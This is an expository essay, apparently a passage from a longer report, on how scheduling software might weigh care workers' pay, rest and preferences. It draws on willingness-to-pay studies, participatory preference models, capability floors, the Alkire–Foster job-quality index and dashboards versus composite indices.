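The reference level does not affect how a carer ranks her own options, but it can affect who counts as worse off. Suppose neither carer has any short gaps, and Ana earns €520 and Bea €500. With no short gaps as the reference, Bea is worse off. With two short gaps as the reference, the system calculates the pay each carer would need to be as well off with two short gaps as she is now. This is €580 for Ana and €640 for Bea, so Ana is worse off. The difference matters if the home wants to give priority to whoever is worst off. JRC replies that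 composite indices involve a similar choice when designers fix the ends of each scale, and that choosing a reference lets policymakers apply different ethical principles. A home that thinks everyone should have proper gaps has a reason to use the first reference, because carers who have proper gaps are then compared by pay alone.

Critics also object to putting a money value on everything, but the unit is arbitrary. The home could express the same preferences in paid hours or free weekends.

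### What job applicants would pay for a better schedule

To weigh these values against each other, a system needs to know the trade-off rates. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, measured such rates during real recruitment for a US call centre. They advertised in 68 metropolitan areas and asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between two descriptions of the job. In the main comparisons, one description was of a 40-hour job on site, Monday to Friday from 9 to 5, and the other had a different arrangement. They varied the difference in hourly pay at random, up to $5 either way. The pay difference at which half the applicants choose each job is the median *willingness to pay* for the arrangement, and the choices at other pay differences show how much willingness to pay varies among applicants.

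| Arrangement, compared with the standard job | Mean value per hour | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one's own schedule | $0.48 | −$0.82 | $1.79 |
| Choosing the number of hours, up to 40 | −$0.22 | −$1.58 | $1.14 |
| Option to work from home | $1.33 | $0.20 | $2.45 |
| Avoiding a schedule that the employer sets a week ahead | $3.41 | $1.63 | $5.20 |

The average applicant would have given up 20% of the average wage of about $17 to avoid a schedule set at the employer's discretion, and 8% for the option to work from home. Almost 40% of applicants would have refused the employer-set schedule even for 25% more pay.

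The negative 25th percentile for setting one's own schedule is partly an artefact of the main model, which fits a symmetrical curve. A model that allows many people to share the same value estimates that about 60% of applicants place no value on this freedom, while a minority value it highly.

Further comparisons suggest that applicants disliked the hours themselves more than the short notice. They wanted as much extra pay for irregular hours that stayed the same every week ($3.42) as for hours that changed at a week's notice. For a fixed schedule that included weekends, they wanted an average of $3.27 extra, but a quarter would have accepted less than $0.76 and another quarter wanted more than $5.77. This spread is more useful than the average to a care home, which has to staff its weekends. It suggests that some people would take those shifts for little extra pay, and that the home could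 do a lot of good by finding out who they are.

### How much valuations vary

Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, priced a wider range of conditions. They gave 1,815 workers ten choices each between two hypothetical jobs, most of them based on the worker's current one. Two conditions and the wage differed each time. Their model assumes that a job's appeal rises with the logarithm of the wage, at a rate δ, and that a good condition adds a fixed amount β. The share of the wage that a worker would give up for the condition is then

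1 − e^(−β/δ)

Workers valued setting their own schedule at 9.0% of the wage, and moderate rather than heavy physical work at 14.9%. They valued the first ten days of paid leave at 16.4% and the next ten at another 6.6%, although ten days is only about 4% of the working year. Moving from the worst combination of conditions to the best was worth 56% of the wage.

Groups differ widely around these averages. Women valued having moderate rather than heavy physical work at 19.0% of the wage, men at 11.6%, and workers aged 62 or over at 30.1%. White workers valued control of their schedule at 10.2% and non-white workers at 4.0%. Individuals within each group will also differ, so weights set by age or sex would still be wrong for many people and would be hard to defend to them.

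Workers' preferences can differ in direction as well as size. *To Each Their Own* (2025) examines what workers would pay to see, or to avoid seeing, information about their peers' performance. The sums were larger among workers who were less certain how their peers were doing. Because some workers want the information and others want to avoid it, their values would offset each other in an average, which could be near zero even when hardly anyone is indifferent.

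The newest estimates also differ from older ones. In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) used the actual job offers and choices of more than 3,000 US technology workers, and found that they would forgo 25% of their pay on average for hybrid or fully remote work, compared with 4.1% in Maestas and colleagues' survey. Cullen and colleagues attribute the gap with earlier studies partly to differences in method, and suggest that existing methods may understate the preference. Their sample was also unusually well paid, with an average offer of about $239,000 a year according to the UCLA Anderson Review. An employer therefore can't safely apply a published estimate to its own staff.

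Asking each worker enough questions to estimate a separate set of weights takes time. A compromise is to sort workers into a few classes with different trade-offs. *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models* (2025) does this for remote work, using eight choices between arrangements that differ in flexibility and pay, with pay ranging from 25% below to 25% above the current wage.

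### Twenty-five shift workers build their own models

In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021) tried to build a separate model for each worker. They recruited 25 US shift workers through Reddit and Facebook. The workers' average age was 29, their average wage was $14.07 an hour, and 11 worked in fast food. The team first interviewed nine other workers and two managers to decide which features to ask about.

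Each worker answered nine questions about every task they might do, such as how stressful it was and how much independence it allowed, and then ranked the tasks. This method suits cases where people already know what they like. Of the eighteen workers who did cashier work, six ranked it as their favourite task, five as their least favourite and seven in between. One enjoyed solving customers' problems, while another found rude customers stressful.

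For schedules, the workers used pairwise comparisons:

1. The worker rated the importance of six features, such as total hours, having the same days each week, and shift type (the combination of day, start time and length).
2. The software showed pairs of schedules that differed in the features the worker cared about, and the worker picked one from each pair. On average this took 28 comparisons.
3. A logistic regression estimated the weights that best explained the choices.
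4. The worker saw these learned weights beside their original ratings, along with the model's accuracy and five schedules in the order the model ranked them, and chose which set of weights to keep.

The workers then did the same for *managerial fairness*, judging in about 34 comparisons which of two colleagues should get a shift. The features included reliability, performance, seniority and having received fewer hours than requested.

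Workers weighted the features of a schedule very differently. Almost every feature mattered most to at least one worker, and some workers would have accepted fewer total hours to get their preferred times or a more consistent week. They agreed more about fairness. Most put reliability and performance first, then need, and gave little weight to seniority or to having volunteered for unpopular shifts.

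The comparisons changed some people's minds. One worker had said she cared most about total hours and a steady number of days. Her learned weights ranked working only on weekdays first and total hours second to last. She agreed with them and planned to tell her manager. On average, the fairness comparisons also lowered the weights on reliability and performance, though these remained the highest.

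In cross-validation, which tests a model on choices left out when fitting it, the schedule models were right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fairness models were right 84% of the time. Lee and colleagues think schedule preferences are more complex than their model allowed. For instance, someone might welcome a long shift on Saturday but not on a day with classes, and a fixed weight on each feature can't express that. Twenty-eight answers are also not many for estimating about five weights.

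Even so, 15 of the 25 workers preferred the learned schedule weights to their own ratings. They paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figure, so their approval is weak evidence that the models were right. People can find a plausible description of themselves convincing even when it predicts little of what they do. None of the 25 followed a schedule built from the models, so the study can't show whether such schedules would have improved their working lives.

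### When colleagues want the same shift

Individual weights do not determine who gets a shift that several people want. One worker asked Lee and colleagues what would happen if many people wanted the morning shift and the employer needed only a few. Workers were understandably unsure how to settle such cases, since their supervisors do not usually consult them.

Their fairness models imply favouring the more reliable and productive colleague first, then the one in greater need. The three managers the team interviewed, all from fast-food restaurants, would instead rotate whose preferences the schedule satisfied, and they preferred satisfying everyone to a similar extent over maximising total satisfaction. One suggested recording how far each person's task preferences were met each week. Another thought it fairest to test several schedules and ask the staff.

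The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the software asked workers who should get one particular shift and they couldn't answer that people should take turns. The feature closest to taking turns was having received fewer preferred shifts in the past. Some workers also wanted a person to review the software's decisions, because a person could show empathy and allow for circumstances the software did not record.

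### Preferences formed under poor options

Low expectations can distort preferences as well as satisfaction scores. For example, a worker who has never had control over her schedule may say that she doesn't care about having it. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if someone formed it by adjusting to limited options. A system that relied on adaptive preferences would give the least to people who had learned to expect the least, while appearing to respect their wishes.

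Maestas and colleagues' data fit this worry. People who controlled their schedules valued that control at 10.6% of the wage, about four percentage points more than people who lacked it. Workers in physically intense jobs placed no detectable value on a job spent mostly sitting, while people in sedentary jobs valued it at 16.0% of the wage. But the same pattern would appear if people who dislike heavy work avoided heavy jobs.

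Follow-up data from 2018 give this second explanation some support. Among workers who had a good condition in 2015, those who kept it had tended to value it more than those who lost it. But among workers who had lacked a condition, there was no clear difference in how much it was valued by those who later gained it and those who didn't. The sample may have been too small, or workers with poor conditions may have less chance to act on what they want.

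Defenders of individual weights reply that a low valuation does not by itself show adaptation, since some people do like night shifts or physical work. If an expert could overrule any preference that looked too modest, someone else would again be setting workers' weights. A better test is whether the valuation rises once the person has tried the alternative. A care home could let staff work a different pattern for a month and then ask them again. Such a trial works well for things people can judge after a month, such as regular weekends off, but poorly for a back injury that takes ten years to develop.

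Weights based on willingness to pay can also disadvantage low-paid workers. In Maestas and colleagues' survey, the lowest-paid fifth of workers valued the best combination of working conditions at 47.9% of their wage, and the highest-paid fifth at 61.4% of a much larger wage. If a system gave unpleasant shifts to whoever would pay least to avoid them, the poorest staff would get most of them.

One remedy is to replace money with points. In IFOW's *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), the philosopher Charlotte Unruh describes a scheduling prototype from the Technical University of Munich in which workers distribute a limited number of points among categories such as travel. If everyone has the same number of points, a well-paid worker can't outbid a poorly paid one, although workers who need the money may still use their points to get more hours.

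### Models that go out of date

A student's classes change each term and a parent's childcare can change suddenly, but a stored model keeps the old weights until someone updates it. Unruh borrows the term "fossilised preference models" for models trained on outdated data. Outdated weights may be hard to notice because the schedule still appears to follow the worker's wishes.

Outdated weights can be updated by asking workers again, and Lee and colleagues recommend using their method repeatedly. Repeating both sets of comparisons would require about 62 answers from each worker, so few employers would do it every month. It would take less effort to let workers change a weight whenever they like and to make old weights expire after, say, six months. Workers' views on fairness probably need updating less often than their schedule preferences, because those views depend less on their circumstances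 in a given term.

Software could instead predict preferences from data on workers' behaviour and update the predictions continuously. Unruh objects that this takes the act of choosing away from the worker, even if the prediction is correct. Prediction also requires the employer to collect more data about people's lives.

### Privacy and strategic answers

A detailed set of weights reveals a lot about a person. Someone who will give up almost anything for free Friday evenings may be religious, and someone who needs every available hour may be in debt. An employer could also use the weights to pay workers less. If the care home knows that Ana would accept a short gap for €30, it has no reason to offer her €50.

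The software could limit what the employer sees by keeping the weights under the worker's control and passing on only the resulting ranking of possible shifts. This would hide the weights, but a manager could still notice that someone never wants Fridays. Unruh argues that the right protection depends on the data and the workplace. In a small team where people already discuss their schedules, a written model of their preferences may reveal little new.

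Workers also have reasons to misstate what they want. Mas and Pallais considered whether applicants hid a desire for flexibility to look more employable. They had promised not to look at the answers before hiring, and a national survey with no job at stake gave a similar average value for setting one's own schedule, 2.5% of pay compared with 2.8% among applicants. This suggests that misstatement was not a large problem for a single question during recruitment, but workers have much more reason to learn how to exploit a roster that uses their answers every week.

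A fixed number of points stops workers from claiming that everything is vital, but they can still gain by misreporting their preferences. A carer who likes mornings and knows that nobody else does can put all her points on free Saturdays and get the mornings anyway. One solution is to draw an order at random each week and have the software give each person in turn their best remaining shifts. Nobody then gains by misreporting, because their answers affect only what they get when their turn comes. But a carer who mildly prefers a free Saturday may get it ahead of one who badly needs it. The manager's idea of tracking past satisfaction would help with this, but workers would have a reason to exaggerate their disappointment if it raised their priority.

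### Choices that reveal no preference

Some answers carry no information about what a person wants. Mas and Pallais showed some applicants two identical jobs, with a note in one description saying that the job was unavailable and to select the other. Thirteen per cent chose the unavailable job. People who answer at random will pick the right job half the time, so this and similar checks imply that just over a quarter of applicants were not paying attention.

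Researchers can correct for this inattention across a large group. If a share α of applicants choose the clearly worse job by accident, and a share Y choose some arrangement, the corrected share is (Y − α)/(1 − 2α). With α at 14.5%, an observed 80% becomes about 92%. The correction changes the extremes of the distribution but not the median. But it can't identify which individuals were inattentive, and a personal model requires that information. A scheduling tool would have to include a few pairs in which one option is obviously better, and ask again if the worker got them wrong.

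What people do at work is also an unreliable guide to their preferences. A courier may accept a late order because she needs the money or fears that refusing will count against her, so a platform that treated her acceptance as a preference for late orders would send her more of them. Wages can mislead too. In US survey data that Mas and Pallais analysed, people whose irregular schedules changed from week to week earned about 8% less than comparable workers. Their experiment found a strong aversion to irregular hours, so the wage gap shouldn't be read as workers accepting lower pay to get them. Workers with fewer options probably end up with both the low pay and the bad hours.

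Refusals are also hard to interpret. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 23% of workers who valued work mainly for its own sake refused even the highest pay offer, compared with 14% of those with a transactional attitude to work. In the first estimates, which left out everyone who refused, the intrinsically motivated group wanted 1.85 percentage points more extra pay than the transactional group. The gap rose to 4.58 points when the refusers were included as if they would have accepted the highest offer. They may have wanted still more, or no amount may have been enough, so a system that requires a figure for every worker would have to make one up for them.

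A deeper objection is that workers may not have settled preferences. JRC reports evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a survey, and that the wording and order of the questions influence them. The worker who changed her mind about weekdays may have discovered a preference she already had, or the exercise may have created it. JRC adds that preferences are likely to be better defined for choices that are simple, familiar and frequent. In Lee and colleagues' study, many workers' weights on total hours, which determine their income, hardly changed during the comparisons. A scheduling tool will therefore get more reliable answers if it asks workers about weeks like those they have already worked than if it asks them to weigh "rest" against "pay". Its questions also have to cover what matters to workers. Unruh gives the example of a worker who cares strongly about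 shift patterns but whose system asks only about tasks.

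## Minimum standards that gains elsewhere cannot buy off

Under both a composite index and a set of personal weights, any good can be traded for another. If an hour of rest is worth some amount of pay, enough pay will always make up for losing it, even for a carer who has hardly slept. Many people think some goods should not be traded this way, at least up to a point. On this view, an employer owes every worker a minimum amount of rest, safety and income. Such a minimum is called a *floor*, and one good can be traded for another only once everybody has reached it.

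### Nussbaum's argument for thresholds

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the best-known defence of this idea, applying it to what governments owe their citizens. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she asks what people must be able to do and be if their lives are to be worthy of human dignity. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Control over one's environment includes being able to use practical reason at work and have relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

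A society is not fully just, however rich it is, unless it secures every capability on the list for every citizen, up to some threshold. It can't make up for neglecting one capability by promoting the others, because every citizen is entitled to all of them.

Nussbaum adds that what people would pay for something is a poor guide to whether they are entitled to it. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but only the vote is a matter of basic justice. The same could be true of rest. Ana would give up €30 to avoid a short gap between shifts and Bea €70, but that doesn't mean Ana has a weaker claim to a night's sleep. A minimum standard also protects workers who have learned to expect little, because it doesn't depend on what they ask for.

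Minimum standards can seem paternalistic. Nussbaum answers that the floor applies to capabilities, so people must have the opportunity but need not take it. A carer with a guaranteed day off could still choose to work it. This answer is less reassuring where employers can pressure people to volunteer, or where the danger is grave. Sehnbruch, González and colleagues, in *The Quality of Employment (QoE) in Nine Latin American Countries*, mention the 33 Chilean miners who spent 69 days trapped underground in 2010. All of them knew the mine was unsafe and had accepted the risk for higher wages. There is a good case for a floor that workers cannot waive for risks like this.

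### Sen's reasons for not fixing a list

Sen has never endorsed a definitive list of capabilities. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he argues that the right list depends on its purpose and on social conditions. In 1947, newly independent India could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health. Now that the internet exists, access to it matters to all Indians. Public argument also changes what people recognise as important, as when feminist economists drew attention to the freedom from fixed family roles. A permanent list would give zero weight, for every purpose, to anything it left out. For example, a list of minimum working conditions written before scheduling software existed might well have omitted notice of shifts.

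Nussbaum objects that without a list and a minimum level, nobody can say whether a society is just. Appealing to freedom in general is not enough, because freedoms conflict. For instance, an employer's freedom to change the rota at the last minute limits the staff's freedom to plan their week.

In practice, the two are closer than this suggests. Nussbaum's list is open to revision and leaves each society to specify the details, while Sen accepts lists for particular purposes and calls Nussbaum's extremely useful for setting out minimal rights. Neither says how many hours of rest are enough, so a care home that followed either would still have to work out the number with its staff or take it from the law.

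Sen also rejects any strict ranking of capabilities. If food always came before shelter, even a tiny improvement in people's diet would count for more than a large improvement in their housing. Floors avoid most of this problem because their priority ends once people reach them. The problem returns when people are below two floors at once and there is no way to raise them above both.

### Working-time limits as floors

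Many countries already guarantee workers a minimum amount of rest. Two International Labour Organization conventions, from 1919 and 1930, set a standard limit of eight hours a day and 48 hours a week, with some exceptions. The EU's Working Time Directive, first adopted in 1993, ordinarily entitles workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and a further 24 hours of rest each week. It also limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime. Sehnbruch and colleagues say the principle behind such limits is that firms should not increase their profits through unhealthy hours.

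A carer who finishes at 10 p.m. and starts again at 7 a.m. gets nine hours off, which breaks the daily rest rule whatever the employer pays. Software can check this easily. The weekly limit is harder to check because it applies to average hours, normally over a period of up to four months. A 60-hour week can be legal, so the system has to keep a running total for each person.

Some of the directive's exceptions matter to care homes. National law or a collective agreement can allow shorter daily rest in residential care, normally on condition that staff get equivalent rest later, so rest is traded only for rest. Countries may also let individual workers agree to exceed the 48-hour average, which is closer to an ordinary exchange of time for money. Overtime premiums are not minimum standards, because an employer willing to pay them can have as many extra hours as the other rules allow.

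### Floors in a scheduling system

The most direct way to build in a floor is to make it a *hard constraint*, one that no allocation may break. If *sᵢⱼ(x)* is the amount of good *j* that worker *i* gets under allocation *x*, and *zⱼ* is the floor for that good, the condition is

sᵢⱼ(x) ≥ zⱼ for every worker i and every protected good j

The floor has to hold for every worker, because a floor on the team's average rest would let one carer go without sleep as long as the others slept well. With ten carers and two protected goods, the system needs 20 constraints.

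Suppose that every carer on each of the four rotas gets that rota's average scores. With floors of 65 for hours and 50 for rest, rota A fails on rest (40), rota B fails on hours (60) and rota D fails on both. Only rota C meets both floors, with 72 for hours and 57 for rest. No weighted average of the two scores ranks C first, so a manager who picks it every week may have two minimums in mind.

Floors do not always determine which rota to choose. With floors of 60 for hours and 40 for rest, all four rotas pass, including D, which is dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) notes that Nussbaum's theory leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds. Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) presents this as deliberate. The theory offers no overall assessment of the quality of life in a society, even for comparison. A scheduler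 has to pick one rota, so it needs a second rule for choices above the floors, such as an index or the workers' own weights.

Another method is to put the objectives in a strict order, so that the system first finds the allocations with the smallest total shortfall below the floors and only then compares their scores. This gives the same result as hard constraints when some allocation meets every floor, and it still returns an answer when none does. The designer can also rank the floors, for instance by putting safety before rest and rest before hours, but Sen's objection then applies in full, because the system would accept a large loss of rest to remove a trivial safety risk. Designers can reduce this problem by treating very small differences as ties.

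Many schedulers use soft constraints instead. A scheduler will break one if the gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty, even though the penalty can look like a floor on the settings page. The table shows the rotas with equal weights, floors of 65 and 50, and two sizes of penalty.

| Rota | Score before penalty | Points below the floors | Score with 1 point off per point below | Score with 2 points off |
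|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 64.5 | 0 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

With the smaller penalty, the system picks B, which falls below the floor on hours. Doubling the penalty makes C the winner, but a new rota that falls below a floor could still beat it. A rota with 100 for hours and 48 for rest would score 74, lose 4 points for its shortfall in rest, and win with 70.

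A large enough penalty does work. These scores can't differ by more than 100, so if shortfalls come in whole points, no gain could outweigh a penalty of more than 100 per point. The system would then behave as if it gave the floors strict priority. If the objective is in euros and has no upper limit, a large enough gain could outweigh any fixed penalty.

### When no rota meets every floor

If the care home raises its floor for rest from 50 to 60, rota C fails as well, by three points. B has plenty of rest but is still five points short on hours. No rota is feasible, so a system with hard constraints will return nothing.

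Staff absences can easily make it impossible to fill every shift while keeping to a minimum standard. A care home that needs two carers on each of its 21 weekly shifts has 42 places to fill. Ten carers limited to five shifts each can fill up to 50. If two of them are off sick, the other eight can fill only 40, so no rota can fill all 42 places within the limit.

Many optimisation programs can identify a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which becomes solvable if any one of them is removed. Here the set would contain the staffing level on each shift and the five-shift limits of the eight available carers. The home would then have to pay an agency carer for two shifts, run two shifts with one carer each, or ask somebody to work a sixth shift. Where the work can wait, the system can drop some of it, as Duckworth and colleagues' model does with the analysts' least urgent tasks.

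A hard floor helps here because it forces someone to notice that the home has too few staff. With a modest penalty instead, the software would give two carers a sixth shift, and the manager might approve the rota without noticing the problem. But residents need care tonight, so a system that returns no rota must at least pass the problem to someone with the authority to solve it.

If the home has to break a floor, it needs a rule for deciding which one. With the rest floor at 60, minimising the total shortfall selects C, which is three points below the rest floor. Putting rest first selects B, which is five points below the hours floor. Counting broken floors gives a three-way tie, because A, B and C each break one. Adding up the shortfalls assumes that a point of rest matters as much as a point of hours, which reintroduces the trade-off rates that the floors were supposed to exclude.

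Nussbaum's theory faces the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* reports that no country yet meets all the thresholds. Nussbaum accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities but holds that the people who lose out have still suffered an injustice. A scheduler can follow this reasoning by recording each breach and giving the affected worker priority for rest in later weeks. Under an ordinary index, nothing more would be owed to that worker once the best total had been chosen.

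### Counting who is below the line

An employer or regulator also needs to know how many people are below the floors, and by how much. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method for this in research on poverty, and the UN now uses it in its Multidimensional Poverty Index. González, Sehnbruch and colleagues (2021), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Measuring Quality of Employment (QoE) Deprivation*, set out the steps for jobs:

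1. Choose the indicators and a cut-off for each, such as a maximum of 48 hours a week.
2. Record which cut-offs each worker misses. The worker is *deprived* in those indicators.
3. Give each indicator a weight, with the weights summing to 1. A worker's deprivation score, *cᵢ*, is the total weight of the indicators in which they are deprived.
4. Choose an overall cut-off, *k*. Workers whose score is at least *k* count as having a poor-quality job.
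5. Calculate the *headcount ratio*, *H*, which is the share of all workers who count.
6. Calculate the *intensity*, *A*, which is the average deprivation score among those who count.
7. Multiply the two to get the final measure, *M₀*.

In a workforce of *n* people, this gives

M₀ = H × A = (1/n) × (the sum of cᵢ over all workers with cᵢ ≥ k)

The headcount alone would miss some changes. If a worker already counted in *H* also loses their pension, *H* stays the same, but *A* and *M₀* rise. The measure can also be broken down by indicator or by group of workers to show where the problem lies.

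Because the method starts from individuals, it can detect overlapping problems that a dashboard of separate indicators misses. Suppose there are two teams of four:

| Worker | Team 1 lacks | Team 2 lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rest and income | Rest |
| 2 | Rest and income | Rest |
| 3 | Nothing | Income |
| 4 | Nothing | Income |

A dashboard would show that 50% of each team is short of rest and 50% is short of income. But in Team 1 two people have both problems and two have neither, while in Team 2 everyone has exactly one.

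Suppose each indicator has a weight of 0.5. If one deprivation is enough to count (*k* = 0.5), Team 1 has a headcount of 50% and an intensity of 100%, while Team 2 has a headcount of 100% and an intensity of 50%. *M₀* is 0.5 for both, so anyone who looked only at *M₀* would miss the difference too. If workers must lack both goods to count (*k* = 1), *M₀* is 0.5 for Team 1 and zero for Team 2.

Which team is worse off can't be calculated, because it is a moral question. If every missed floor wrongs the person who falls below it, twice as many people have been wronged on Team 2. If problems make each other worse, as exhaustion and debt probably do, Team 1 is worse off. Either way, an employer needs to know who is affected in order to help them.

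In *Stuck in a bad job?*, Sehnbruch, Prieto and Vidal also used the individual scores to follow the same Chilean workers across survey waves. They found that people in bad jobs, especially women, rarely moved into good ones. Separate national averages for pay, contracts and hours could not have shown this.

### Job quality in nine Latin American countries

The Quality of Employment index applies the Alkire–Foster method to workers aged 18 to 65, using national surveys from 2015. It has five indicators in three equally weighted dimensions:

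| Dimension | A worker is deprived if they | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Earn less than the cost of six basic food baskets a month | 1/3 |
| Stability | Are self-employed or have no written contract | 1/6 |
| Stability | Have been in the job for less than three years (one year if aged 18 to 24) | 1/6 |
| Conditions | Do not belong to a pension scheme | 1/6 |
| Conditions | Work more than 48 hours a week | 1/6 |

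The overall cut-off is one third. Low income is therefore enough on its own, and otherwise a worker must be deprived in at least two of the other four indicators. Sehnbruch and colleagues report these results:

| Country | Headcount (H) | Intensity (A) | M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 37.9% | 49.9% | 0.189 |
| Uruguay | 43.6% | 53.9% | 0.235 |
| Brazil | 52.4% | 54.6% | 0.286 |
| Ecuador | 61.9% | 58.6% | 0.363 |
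| Colombia | 68.6% | 60.7% | 0.416 |
| Peru | 76.5% | 57.9% | 0.443 |
| Bolivia | 82.9% | 63.6% | 0.527 |
| Mexico | 84.2% | 62.9% | 0.529 |
| Paraguay | 85.6% | 63.8% | 0.546 |

Mexico's unemployment rate was only 4.7%, but more than four in five of its workers had poor-quality jobs by this measure. Bolivia has almost the same *M₀* for different reasons. Low income affects 73% of workers in Mexico and 49% in Bolivia, while 56% of workers in Mexico and 77% in Bolivia have no pension scheme.

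Income is the only cut-off that the index treats as a floor in Nussbaum's sense. Someone with good pay, a contract, a pension and ten years in the job could work 70 hours a week and not count as deprived, because their deprivation score would be only one sixth. Sehnbruch and colleagues intend this, since a well-paid person may reasonably choose to give up one of the other goods. The index's weights therefore determine when other goods make up for excessive hours.

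The weights also affect the comparison between the two best performers. A larger share of workers meets all five standards in Uruguay (34%) than in Chile (30%), but Uruguay still has the higher headcount. One reason is that low income, which is enough on its own to include a worker in the headcount, is more common in Uruguay. Chile's most common problem is short tenure, which has half the weight of low income and only puts a worker in the headcount when combined with a second problem.

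An overall cut-off of one sixth would prevent this kind of trading, because missing any one standard would be enough for a job to count as poor quality. But 90.4% of Peruvian workers would then count as having poor-quality jobs, which would not help a government decide whom to support first. Only 2.6% would count if workers had to miss every standard. A cut-off between these two is reasonable for setting priorities, but the one-sixth cut-off is the right one for deciding whether an employer has met its obligations to each worker.

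### Where to draw the line

Critics say that any cut-off is arbitrary, and the index gives them some evidence. Sehnbruch and colleagues do give reasons for their line of six food baskets. The official poverty line is two baskets per person, so a worker with one dependant needs four, and the other two leave a margin for setbacks and for taking part in the labour market. But when they tried a line of eight baskets, to allow for larger families, the share of Chilean workers below the line rose from 23% to 52%. They also give the limit on hours as 48 in their text and 45 in their table of indicators. *Stuck in a bad job?* uses 45, based on Chile's statutory limit, and shortens the tenure requirement from three years to two.

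The ranking of countries is fairly stable despite this. Chile does best and Paraguay worst at every overall cut-off that Sehnbruch and colleagues tested. Chile also stays first under five different sets of weights, though Ecuador falls from fourth to sixth when income gets half the weight. A stable ranking is less helpful for a scheduler, which has to decide whether a particular person's week is acceptable, because moving the cut-off can change that decision even if every country keeps its rank.

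The defenders' best reply is that a somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful. The EU could have required ten or twelve hours of daily rest instead of eleven, but three hours would clearly have been too few. A definite number also lets workers and inspectors tell when an employer has broken the rule, which they could not do with a duty to provide "reasonable" rest.

More seriously, a floor ignores differences on either side of it. In the index, a 49-hour week counts the same as an 80-hour week, and a worker who goes from 47 hours to 35 has gained nothing. A scheduler with a rest floor of 50 would reject a rota at 49 but treat 51 and 90 as equally good unless its objective also included rest. Harm from tiredness presumably varies on both sides of the floor. A care home could set a hard floor where the danger is clear and use an index with a low β above it, so that an extra hour of rest still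 counts, and counts most for carers who have only just enough.

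## Separate measures, ranked only where reasonable weightings agree

Floors rule out the worst rotas, but a care home still has to choose among those that pass, and its staff may never agree on how much rest an extra paid hour is worth. Some economists and philosophers think the staff don't need to agree. They would measure pay, rest and safety separately, and call one rota better than another only if it is better under every reasonable way of weighting the three.

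### The case for dashboards

In its 2009 report on measuring social progress, a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi held that quality of life requires several indicators. In *On dashboards and indicators*, the economist Fleurbaey (2026) quotes the commission's complaint that designers of composite indices often publish their weights but seldom explain or justify what the weights imply. A later OECD report that takes up the commission's work still advocates a dashboard, based on a national dialogue about the country's values.

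Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, made a similar case about poverty in 2011. He accepted that poverty has many dimensions but saw little reason to combine them into one index. Most policies act on one dimension at a time, so the people running them need the separate figures.

Carnegie UK Trust and RSA's *Measuring Good Work* (2018) applies this reasoning to jobs. A working group of employers, unions and researchers reviewed more than 100 survey questions and chose 18 measures in seven dimensions, from guaranteed hours to relations with the line manager. The group rejected a single figure for job quality because each aspect may need a different policy, and because choosing weights can be "highly subjective and sometimes arbitrary". People would quickly disagree, for example, about whether pay should count for more than satisfaction with pay. The group proposed a dashboard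 with arrows showing whether each measure is improving, steady or getting worse.

At the time, Northern Ireland's government was planning a single "Better Jobs Index". Wilson (2018), in *Measuring Job Quality*, sided with the working group, arguing that an average hides changes in particular indicators and makes it harder to see which policy would help. Wilson also asked whether a job would count as "better" after small gains in many aspects, or only after a big gain in one.

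### Someone still has to choose

*An Exploration of Some Composite and Individualistic Indices* points out that a dashboard can rank two situations only when every dimension moves in the same direction. Rota A gives the care home's staff more of the hours they want and rota B gives them more rest, so a dashboard can't rank the two rotas. A manager who picks A has still made a trade-off, but the dashboard doesn't record it.

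Fleurbaey makes this objection in general terms. If people who use a dashboard make consistent decisions, those decisions reflect a ranking of the options that a numerical objective can represent. They have just had to construct the objective themselves. A UN document on composite indices likewise treats weights as value judgements, "whether one is designing a composite metric or a dashboard".

The working group suggested that the government look into a summary score for each dimension, equal to the number of measures that improved minus the number that got worse. This score gives every measure the same weight, though the group presented it as an alternative to weighting. It also ignores the size of the changes. The health and safety dimension has two measures, physical injury and mental health. If the injury figures improved by 4 percentage points and the mental health figures worsened by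 20, the score would be zero.

Fleurbaey concludes that indices and dashboards should be used together, because an index shows whether things have improved and a dashboard shows why. The index should come first, since a list of domains drawn up without a theory offers no principled way to combine them, and designers then fall back on equal weights. Because no single index can satisfy a society that disagrees about ethics, Fleurbaey would publish several, each with its own dashboard, for egalitarians, libertarians, meritocrats and utilitarians. He would exclude only views that are inconsistent or based on abhorrent principles such as racism.

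Several indices are fine for describing a country, but a scheduler has to produce one rota, and the indices may rank the possible rotas differently. Fleurbaey's argument also assumes that the decision-maker can rank every pair of options. A decision-maker can rank only the clear cases, leave the others open, and still be consistent.

### Ranking with a range of weights

The care home could do this in three steps:

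1. Remove the dominated rotas.
2. Agree on a range of weights that reasonable people could defend.
3. Rank one rota above another only if it scores at least as high under every weighting in the range, and higher under at least one.

If *W* is the set of admitted weightings and *S_w(x)* is the score of rota *x* under weighting *w*, then *x* ranks above *y* when

S_w(x) ≥ S_w(y) for every w in W, and S_w(x) > S_w(y) for some w in W

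If one weighting favours *x* and another favours *y*, the two are *unranked*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The result is a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs and leaves others unranked.

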